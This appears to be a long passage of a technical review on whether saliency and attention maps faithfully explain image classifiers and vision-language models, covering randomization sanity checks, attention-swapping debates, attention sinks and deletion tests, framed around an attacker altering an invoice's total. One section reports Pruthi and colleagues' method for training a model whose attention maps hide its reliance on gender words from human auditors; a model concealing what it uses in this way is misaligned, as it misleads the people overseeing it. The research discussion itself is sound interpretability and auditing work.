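In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and draws the map again for the same image. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down, until no learned weights remained, and also randomized one layer at a time. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95 percent of the wrong labels, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan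 looks the same after training on random diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the disease.

To compare two maps, they used Spearman correlation between the pixel scores, with and without their plus and minus signs. They also used a measure based on the direction of edges, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two pictures by brightness, contrast and pattern.

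On a large ImageNet classifier and several smaller networks, plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the model was randomized, so they passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed.

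Integrated gradients passed or failed depending on the measure. When the scores kept their signs, their correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when only absolute values were compared. A viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several more blocks of layers were randomized. This happens because the method multiplies each score by $(x_i-x_i')$, the difference between the input and the baseline. With a white baseline, this factor sets the score of blank paper to zero, so the map would trace the invoice's printing even for a network that had never been trained on documents.

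Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. The guided backpropagation maps looked strikingly similar to that output. A tiny network can show how this happens. It slides one random 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, and so does the gradient. The gradient map of an untrained network can therefore outline the objects in a picture.

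### Why the same method can pass and fail

A map of a random network can also be right by accident. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspected that ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show single, centered objects. They designed tasks in which the right map should differ from the accidental one. In one, they took half the digits, erased the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labeled the pair by the espresso alone. Guided backpropagation passed this second test, because it highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained for the task and both photographs when it was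 not.

The invoice resembles the paired photographs more than a lone digit, because the page has many printed items and the answer depends on one. But Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Their conclusion also gives users of guided backpropagation little reassurance. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass on these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld argue that the check may be too weak to help anyone choose between methods.

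Results on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them, also suggest that the outcome of a randomization test depends on more than the attribution method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four attribution methods to three detectors and scored by eye how much the maps changed on 15 images. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on one detector, 5 on the second and 1 on the third. The first detector has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation there is the same as the plain gradient. On the third, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern that SSIM counted as similarity. The sample is small and the scoring is subjective.

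In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested saliency methods on three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation was clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients at finding regions that mattered to the prediction, which conflicts with the randomization results, where it does worse than both.

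One reason lies in the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor nearly vanishes and the maps count as completely different. Pure noise thus gets an almost perfect result, and speckled gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

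The other reason is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to survive. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed the next layer through random weights, and every neuron in the first group is at least ten times as active as any in the second. When the first group's contribution is positive, the formula of Binder and colleagues gives the second group at most about a 3 percent chance of exceeding it. In networks with residual connections, randomizing one layer may hardly change the output, and a map that changes completely in that situation should be distrusted.

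The deletion results do not settle which test is more reliable. Binder and colleagues concede that blurred images are partly implausible inputs, and Srinivas and Fleuret's erasure experiment showed that a map from a different network can do well at finding pixels that matter. Binder and colleagues recommend keeping randomization as a pass-or-fail test but not using it to rank the methods that pass.

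Used that way, the test can only rule maps out. A map that stays the same when every weight is random does not depend on what the model learned, so it is useless to the security engineer. A change in the map shows only that it depends on the weights in some way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. In the three-patch example, the attention map would pass, because attention weights come from learned queries and keys and would change under randomization. But it would still rank patch 3 last, even though that is the only patch through which the attacker could flip the answer.

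### Swapping attention weights

Language model researchers had a similar dispute about attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes text in both directions, with an attention layer on top.

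Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of word pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On movie reviews, τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so they agreed on about 69 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Between attention and the effect of leaving out single words, τ was about 0.30. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, τ between attention and gradients was only 0.08 to 0.13.

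When a simpler encoder processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on movie reviews rose to about 0.65. Some of this correlation is expected because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients, and such a gradient contains the attention weight as a factor, as in the formula of Lopardo and colleagues. But agreement with the leave-one-out scores, which have no such factor, also rose, by about 0.375 on average. The BiLSTM therefore probably weakens the agreement, because it mixes information from different words before attention is applied.

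To test the second property, they changed only the attention weights and left the rest of the trained network as it was. Shuffling the weights among the words often had little effect on the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the substitute highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The clearest exception was hospital records of diabetic patients, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

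*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) uses an easier test, checking whether attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer, rather than the original words, by importance. It deletes inputs as in the three-patch example. In a recurrent model that attends over sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence usually shifted the output more than removing a random one, but in 84 to 90 percent of documents neither removal changed the predicted class. Redundant evidence probably explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sports may each reveal the topic.

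Next they removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the predicted class changed. Ranking by attention took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight often took fewer still. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without an encoder, attention was generally as good as gradients or better. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) likewise found that attention tracks the importance of a model's intermediate vectors better than that of the input words.

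VLMs' image encoders also mix information between patches before the language model attends to them, so in this respect VLMs are closer to the recurrent models, on which attention did badly.

### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the swapping experiment. They argued that attention weights come from a component trained with the rest of the network, so weights put in by hand don't belong to any trained model. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that the search had too much freedom. An average movie review has 179 tokens, and the model turns their weighted sum into one number, so many sets of weights will give the same result.

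In their simplest experiment, they fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. It performed almost as well on two news datasets, which suggests that attention contributed little there and that swapping it does not prove much. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a good deal among these ordinary models, so large differences produced by deliberately swapping attention are less impressive.

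Another experiment tested whether the weights carry usable information by training a small network that sees each word in isolation and giving it fixed attention weights from various sources. The table shows the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect classification.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
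| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the small network more than the weights it learned on its own. The adversarial weights came from complete models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the original's predictions while attending differently. The adversarial weights were much worse guides, except on anemia, where the adversary stayed closer to the original.

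Still, such adversarial models exist. One for long reviews had an F1 score of 0.906, on par with the original, although its attention differed from the original's by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. The substitute attention patterns that Jain and Wallace found separately for each review differed more. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that even the search for adversarial models was too narrow, because a model that must repeat the original's mistakes is likely to learn similar patterns and attend to similar words.

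How easily attention can be swapped also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), such adversaries trained for question answering and sentence inference did not end up with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter had noticed that question answering was also harder to manipulate in the earlier experiments. A VLM that writes out an amount has many more possible outputs than a two-way classifier, so swapping its attention may be harder than the results on movie reviews suggest.

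The reply supports a modest use of attention maps. Trained weights are not arbitrary, and a map of them can be one plausible account of a prediction even if others exist. But the reply doesn't establish that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that their adversarial models should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation. The small network's success is also ambiguous, because it shows that the weights contain information about which words matter for the task, which can be useful to any model.

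The accounts clerk may need only one plausible explanation of "418 dollars". The security engineer needs to know every place where a change could alter the total, and a map that gives only one of several explanations can leave out the place an attacker would choose. The swapping experiments also set attention weights directly, which an attacker who can change only pixels cannot do.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

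Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can make attention maps misleading on purpose. They chose a set of words that the model should appear to ignore and added a penalty to its training loss:

$$R=-\lambda\log\left(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\right)$$

Here *I* is the set of forbidden words, $\alpha_t$ is the attention on word *t*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.3 when 90 percent of attention is on forbidden words and 0.01 when 1 percent is. The model is not penalized for using the words by another route.

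One task was to use short biographies to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, in data where gender was a strong clue. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50.3 percent of its attention on words such as "Ms." and "he" and had 96.4 percent accuracy. The penalty reduced that share to below 0.01 percent, and accuracy was 96.7 percent. A model trained without the gender words reached only 93.3 percent, so the penalized model was evidently still using them. In another task, which used movie reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached, penalizing attention to the review cut the BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9 to 61.0 percent, though the larger language model BERT stayed above 90 percent.

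The models got around the penalty in at least two ways. In a task that depended entirely on pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues removed all remaining attention to the pronouns after training, and the BiLSTM was still right more than 99 percent of the time. It had passed the information to neighboring words before the attention layer. A model without an encoder could not do this, and its accuracy dropped to about 50 percent. It had learned much longer vectors for the pronouns to make up for their tiny weights. Training had therefore produced the same mismatch between weight and contribution as in the three-patch example.

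Three graduate students who looked at highlighted biographies did not notice that the penalized model's highlights were misleading. They judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalized model's. They rated the trustworthiness of the misleading highlights at 2.67 out of 4, against 3.00 for the originals. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so this doesn't show that most attention maps are misleading. But an engineer who audits a model from an outside supplier cannot rule out a misleading map by looking at it.

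### Randomization tests on recent models

Recent results on vision transformers, the kind of encoder most VLMs use, show that the choice of similarity measure still decides the outcome. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomized a transformer's attention layers from the top down and reports that its attention-based maps broke up, which is a pass. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized all of a transformer's parameters and compared the maps before and after on 28 cases, with these results for four of its six methods:

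| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout (a variant) | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE fails almost completely by cosine similarity but passes by the other two measures, since unrelated rankings would overlap by about 0.10. Cosine similarity is misleading for nearly flat maps. For example, maps with scores of (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 10) have a cosine of 0.997 but different brightest cells. The overlap of the top cells is more relevant for choosing where to attack or defend, and rollout's overlap is still about two and a half times the chance level with no learned weights left. Some of what rollout highlights therefore evidently comes from the architecture or the image.

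*FedXCrop* (2026) tested saliency maps on crop-disease classifiers. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, pointed to diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did. But after the final classifier and the last feature block were randomized, SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's good localization thus came partly from the leaf's appearance rather than from what the network had learned about disease. *Playing the network backward* (2026) traced paths of computation through image classifiers and found that they diverged from the original paths starting at the first randomized layer, while some saliency maps kept their structure.

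Few of these tests have been run on VLMs. There seems to be no weight-randomization test from 2025 or 2026 of a VLM that generates written answers. *RiVaT-Fuse* (2026), which describes a multimodal prediction model, cites both Adebayo and colleagues and Jain and Wallace but states that its evaluation included no randomization checks. Audits of VLM maps have instead altered the image by blanking it, swapping it or hiding patches, as *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) did with medical models.

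A weight-randomization test is feasible on a VLM, but the tester would have to fix the answer in advance and draw the map for the score of "418" each time, because a language model with random weights no longer writes a sensible answer. Randomizing the encoder, the projector and the language model separately would show which of them the map depends on. Binder and colleagues' objection applies here because transformer blocks have residual connections. A map that keeps some of its structure after one part is randomized may correctly show what the rest of the model still does.

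## Where attention goes in vision-language models, and whether it tracks errors

In a trained VLM, some bright spots on the attention map appear whatever the question is. Anyone interpreting the map for an invoice image has to discount these spots first.

### Attention sinks and bright borders

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) mapped LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to a single picture as it processed different words. The maps for "knife" and "cup" both highlighted the same few background patches, unrelated to either object. The researchers traced this to the patches' hidden states, the vectors that represent them inside the model. In these patches, called visual attention sinks, one or two entries of the vector are enormous. The same entries are enormous in the token that marks the start of every text, which is the best-known attention sink in language models.

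For a hidden state *x* with *D* entries, Kang and colleagues measure

$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in \mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} x_i^2}}$$

and count the token as a sink if the result is at least 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sink entries are numbers 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096. At the threshold, a single entry makes up about 10 percent of the vector's squared length, 400 times its even share.

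They then stopped the text positions from reading the sink tokens, and performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it significantly. Sinks also added much less to the text positions' vectors than other visual tokens did. Sinks therefore resemble patch 1 in the three-patch example, which has a large weight and a tiny value.

The security engineer therefore has no reason to defend a spot just because it is a bright sink. But the experiment didn't change the image's pixels, so it doesn't show that the spot is safe to ignore. An attacker who prints a false total on a blank background patch also changes that patch's hidden state, and the patch may no longer be a sink.

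Sinks are not the only distortion. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, found that attention concentrates along the edge of the image. They ran four VLMs on 1,800 pairs of images and questions, recorded the attention on every patch at every layer and head, and computed an enrichment score for any set of patches *S*:

$$En(S)=\frac{\text{share of visual attention on } S}{\text{share of image patches in } S}$$

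A value of 1 means the set gets its proportional share. For comparison, the same measure was computed from boxes that people drew around the regions they considered important for the answer.

| Enrichment | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | GLM-4.1V-Thinking | Nemotron-Omni | Human boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border patches | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| All other patches | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
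| Most enriched patch | 6.64 (top left) | 2.29 (bottom left) | 7.79 (top right) | 3.86 (top right) | 1.87 (not on the border) |

On a 12 × 12 grid, 44 of the 144 patches (31 percent) lie on the border. An enrichment of 1.20 would give them 37 percent of the attention, a mild excess. The excess is much larger at the corners. In all four models the most enriched patch is a corner, and in GLM-4.1V-Thinking that patch gets almost eight times an even share.

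The total is near a corner of the invoice, so this bias matters to the clerk. A bright corner on the map means little unless it is brighter than it would be for an unrelated question. Subtracting such a baseline map, as *Beyond Static Cropping* does, should remove much of the bias, because sinks stay in place from word to word.

Correcting the bias does not by itself improve answers. Berger and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward for attention inside a fixed rectangle in the middle of the image. It averaged 63.4 on 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 when trained the same way without an attention reward. Rewarding attention to the objects the model mentions in its reasoning raised the average to 64.3.

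### The heads and layers that locate objects

Averaging over all heads mixes these distortions with much better maps. In a second paper, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for heads that find the object a phrase refers to. They first kept the heads that put a good deal of their attention on the image, at least 24 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Then they marked the patches with above-average attention, grouped neighboring ones into clusters, and computed

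$$H=-\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

where $P(C_i)$ is cluster *i*'s share of the marked patches. A map with one cluster scores 0, and one with three equal clusters scores 1.10. For each of 1,000 pictures with a phrase, they noted the ten heads with the lowest scores, and they ranked heads by how often they made this list.

The selection never uses the object's true position, yet the maps of higher-ranked heads overlapped the right object more, with rank correlations above 0.7 in every model. Combining the maps of just three heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.5 on RefCOCO, a standard test of finding the object that a phrase describes, compared with 87.0 for Shikra-7B, a VLM trained to output such locations. The average map over all heads was too noisy to be much use.

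Even when a head locates an object, the model's answer may not depend on that head. To test for this dependence in *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels, asked about each panel in turn, and scored every head by how much attention it put on the panel in question. The attention of the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads also moved from panel to panel as the model narrated the strip. Gandikota and Bau then forced these heads to attend to one chosen panel while asking a general question about the strip. The answer described that panel 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. The same intervention did not redirect the answer when applied to random heads, and it produced gibberish when applied to all heads.

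This is much better evidence of faithfulness than overlap with a human-drawn box. It also shows that the choice of heads matters a great deal. When Gandikota and Bau compared their set with two earlier ones, including Kang and colleagues', only 13 heads were in the top 100 of all three. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) adds that these "gaze heads" mostly serve a single step, in which the model reads the content of a region. The published top 100 contains 23 of the 32 heads the paper identifies for that step, but only 3 of the 18 that help select the region and none of the 16 that handle language. A map made from gaze heads would therefore omit much of the computation that decides which line of the invoice to read.

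Depth matters as well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used documents, receipts and photographs in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They computed the AUROC for telling evidence patches from other patches by their attention:

| | All layers | First half | Second half | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.759 | 0.682 | 0.780 | 0.836 |
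| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.685 | 0.594 | 0.795 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.570 | 0.513 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.681 | 0.812 |

The last column uses the best tenth of the layers, which Liu and colleagues identify with about a hundred annotated examples, and it includes some smoothing and removal of isolated bright patches. For Qwen2.5-VL 32B, attention in the first half of the layers is almost useless for finding the evidence, and including it brings the overall average close to chance. Averaging every layer may therefore make it look as if the model ignored the invoice's total when it didn't.

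### Whether focused attention means a correct answer

The AUROCs above measure whether attention finds the evidence, but the clerk wants to predict whether "418 dollars" is right. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common belief that a sharply focused attention map signals a trustworthy answer. A companion paper by Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, covers the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

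They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 3,090 items: 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, 90 open-ended questions, and 1,000 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. At each layer, they averaged attention over heads and answer tokens, then measured the resulting map's entropy and counted its separate bright clusters beyond the first. For LLaVA's 576 patches, entropy runs from 0, when one patch gets all the attention, to 6.36, when every patch gets the same amount.

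Neither cluster count nor entropy had any visible relation to correctness. The correlation was 0.001 for cluster count (95 percent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). With this many items, the test would probably have detected an overall correlation as weak as 0.1.

To test whether the two summary numbers discard useful information, Mann and colleagues trained classifiers on attention with the correct labels available. One that used 11 features of the maps was right 52 to 55 percent of the time, close to chance. A larger one used LLaVA's complete maps from all 32 layers, 18,432 numbers per question, and reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. So attention contains some information about errors, though not in a form that a person could read off a heatmap. A probe (a small classifier) trained on the hidden state of LLaVA's best layer reached 0.956 on the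 same benchmark.

The full comparison on POPE is less one-sided than those two figures suggest:

| AUROC for predicting a correct answer | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy and cluster count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

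For PaliGemma, the probe does worse than asking the model ten times and counting votes. The layer matters too, because a linear probe on LLaVA's last layer reached only 0.620, below the attention classifier. For all three models, the companion paper lists the same probe scores, to three decimals, for the 90 open-ended questions as for POPE. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the POPE results are the ones to rely on.

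A more basic limitation of the near-zero correlations is that entropy and cluster count measure how concentrated attention is, but not where it falls. If a map put all its attention on a sink in the top left corner, it would score as perfectly focused on both measures. Averaging over heads also obscures the few that locate objects. When Mann and colleagues selected heads by their direct effect on the output, the best combination of attention features explained at most 8 percent of the variation in correctness in PaliGemma, and less than 1 percent in the other two models. The 8 percent figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which is weak but not zero.

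Some evidence suggests that measuring where attention lands would work better. Berger and colleagues scored each head of Qwen3-VL-8B by how well its attention matched the objects mentioned in the model's reasoning, then picked the two heads whose scores correlated best with accuracy. They found a similar correlation on a second dataset, which matters because picking the best two of 1,152 heads is bound to inflate the correlation on the data used to pick them.

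Mann and colleagues also inspected 100 LLaVA failures on POPE. In about 15 percent of them, attention formed a single tight cluster on the right object and the answer was still wrong. For example, when asked whether there was a chair, the model attended only to the chair and answered "no". Attention was widely scattered in about 22 percent of the correct cases, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. Mann and colleagues argue that these patterns offset each other in the overall correlation. That can't be the whole explanation, because POPE asks mainly about single objects and the simple attention measures were at chance there too.

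Hiding the most-attended patches did reduce accuracy. Mann and colleagues conclude that the models need attention to gather visual features, but that the shape of that attention does not show whether they will interpret those features correctly. They limit this claim to models of the size they tested, and larger models may behave differently.

### Finding the evidence without using it

Earlier work, such as *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), used middle-layer attention to the image to look for signs of hallucinated objects, meaning objects that the model names although they aren't there. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) finds that hallucination is unrelated to how much attention goes to the image. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector to see which words score highest. When LLaVA-style models correctly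 name a suitcase, the top words for the patches with the most attention include fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When they name an object that isn't there, the attended patch may be a blur on the ground, and the object's name is not among its top words.

Here the model attends to something that does not support its answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* documents the opposite failure, in which the model attends to good evidence but still answers wrongly. Across several model families, Liu and colleagues found that deep layers gave the marked evidence much more attention than the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, the deep layers attended to the text the model needed, but the model wrote "nano receiver" after "Logitech", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

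If a model already attends to the evidence, making that evidence more prominent might help the model use it. Liu and colleagues turned the deep-layer map into a smooth mask with values *e* between 0 and 1, multiplied each pixel by 0.5 + 0.5*e*, and asked the question again. This leaves pixels unchanged where *e* is 1 and halves their brightness where *e* is 0. On four sets of questions about documents, receipts and photographs with text, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models.

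LLaVA-NeXT 7B gained the most, rising 11.1 points from 38.5 to 49.6 percent. But for technical reasons, Liu and colleagues made the masks for the LLaVA and InternVL models with Qwen2.5-VL's attention. LLaVA's gain therefore shows that the highlighted regions were useful, but it doesn't show that LLaVA's own attention had found them. The Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own attention maps, gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, which better supports the idea that a model can locate evidence and fail to use it.

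Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, separate finding an object from recognizing its properties. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. A classifier based on attention distinguished the object's region from the rest of the image almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.96. Attention was much less useful for identifying the property, with AUROCs in LLaVA of 0.83 for color, 0.78 for material and 0.69 for shape. A probe that used the logit lens to check whether the object's patches favored the right word over the alternatives reached 0.97, 0.97 and 0.91.

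Using attention to detect the object and the logit-lens probe to detect the property, they estimate that the visual tokens contained the needed information in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. For example, a model might call a red traffic light green even though "red" was available in its visual tokens. After correcting for the probe's mistakes, the shares are at least 77.5 and 61.0 percent, under an assumption about how the probe reacts when noise obscures the object.

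Next they added 2 to the attention logits of every visual token inside the object's box, at every layer and head, the same shift as the attacker's in the three-patch example. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had found the needed information, and 12 percent of the other errors. It also turned 4.74 percent of previously correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 3.26 percent for a shift of 1 and 9.99 percent for a shift of 3.

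These percentages are easy to misread because they have different bases. If a model gets 392 of 1,000 questions wrong, about LLaVA's rate here, and the needed information is present in 84.4 percent of those errors, the intervention would fix about 91 answers and break about 29. That is an improvement, but about 300 of the original errors remain despite far more attention to the right object. The intervention also requires someone to mark the object first, so Veikherman and colleagues present it as a proof of concept rather than a method of correction.

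Mann and colleagues' correlations and the localization results are compatible because a model can find the evidence and still answer incorrectly. Suppose a model reads 80 percent of invoices correctly, and its attention is on the printed total in 90 percent of the correct cases and 85 percent of the wrong ones. The map would locate the total very well. But when it highlights the total, the chance that the answer is correct rises only from 80 to 81 percent, and the AUROC for predicting correctness is 0.525. A map can be informative about errors only to the extent that attention differs between right and wrong answers, and in these experiments the model often attends to the right place in both cases.

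### From wrong answers to attacks

Attention maps can help an engineer choose where to attack an image even if the correlation between focus and errors is zero. Mann and colleagues tested whether images with more focused maps had better answers, whereas the engineer compares regions within one image. If every invoice in a set had an equally focused map, and the brightest patch were always the easiest to attack, focus would have no correlation with errors because it never varies, but the map would still show the attacker the best patch on each invoice.

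Even a strong correlation between attention and errors would not establish that attention maps reveal where a model is vulnerable. A blurry scan may both scatter the model's attention and make the digits hard to read, so scattered attention and errors would occur together even if neither caused the other. Ordinary errors also come from unaltered images, and a model that reads every clean invoice correctly may still change its answer when someone alters a few pixels.

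The intervention studies are closer to the engineer's problem because they change attention and observe the result. Gandikota and Bau show that controlling the gaze heads largely controls which region the model describes, and Veikherman and colleagues show that extra attention to the right object can make a correct answer wrong. But in both cases the experimenters set attention directly, as Jain and Wallace did, whereas an attacker would shift it by changing pixels. The pixels that shift attention most effectively are not necessarily the ones that receive it.

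Some results even suggest that regions that are dim on an attention map have a good deal of influence. When Liu and colleagues darkened the low-attention parts of the image, many answers changed. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five VLMs to count things in altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models were right only 17 percent of the time and usually gave the familiar number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so much of the error came from outside the altered detail. Because they removed the whole background at once, the result does not show which parts of it mattered or whether those parts would be dim on an attention map. To learn whether a map helps an attacker, one would have to attack bright, dim and random regions of the same size, under the same limit, and compare the success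 rates.

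## Hiding parts of the image and watching the answer

Covering a region of the invoice and asking for the total again shows directly whether the answer depends on that region. Experimenters use this to check heatmaps in two ways. In the deletion test, they cover a heatmap's top-ranked regions together. To build a causal map, they cover one patch at a time, record how much the output changes, and arrange the changes on the image grid. They then use a rank correlation to measure how well the heatmap agrees with the causal map.

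That correlation can depend heavily on how the experimenter treats patches whose deletion raises the score. In the three-patch example, deleting patch 1 raised the score by 0.63, deleting patch 2 lowered it by 0.41, and deleting patch 3 raised it by 0.15. If a rise counts as negative importance, the patches rank 2, 3, 1, and the Spearman correlation with the attention weights is −0.5. If only the size of the change counts, they rank 1, 2, 3, and the correlation is 1.

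### Deleting the brightest cells

*AnswerMap* compares its own band-by-band maps with other maps in a deletion test on Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers used 400 questions about writing in photographs from TextVQA and 800 about objects and how they relate from GQA. They grayed out the top 8 of 64 cells in each map, or 12.5 percent of the image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed.

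| Map used to choose the cells | TextVQA | TextVQA, blur instead of gray | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 54.0 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 49.0 | 18.2 |
| Gradient relevancy | 36.8 | 36.5 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 19.3 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 19.6 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 8.7 | 4.5 |

Gradient relevancy, a method from Chefer and colleagues, weights attention by its gradient. It did about twice as well as attention alone on TextVQA and far better on GQA.

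If the text needed for an answer always sat in one cell, and covering that cell always changed the answer, covering random cells would change 12.5 percent of answers and a perfect map would change all of them. On TextVQA, attention at its best layer reached 18.8 percent, more than twice the measured rate for random cells but only about a third of AnswerMap's. On GQA, attention did no better than random cells. It scored 1.5 points lower, but that gap is at most 12 answers and could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that attention avoids the relevant regions.

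The "best layer" is the one, out of 36, whose attention most closely matched the model's answers when the researchers asked it to point at objects. A different layer, or a few well-chosen heads, might be better for choosing which cells to delete. The researchers also tried the localization heads of Kang and colleagues, but they chose the heads separately for each image, whereas the original method ranks them over many images. Deleting the cells that these heads highlighted changed no more answers than deleting random cells.

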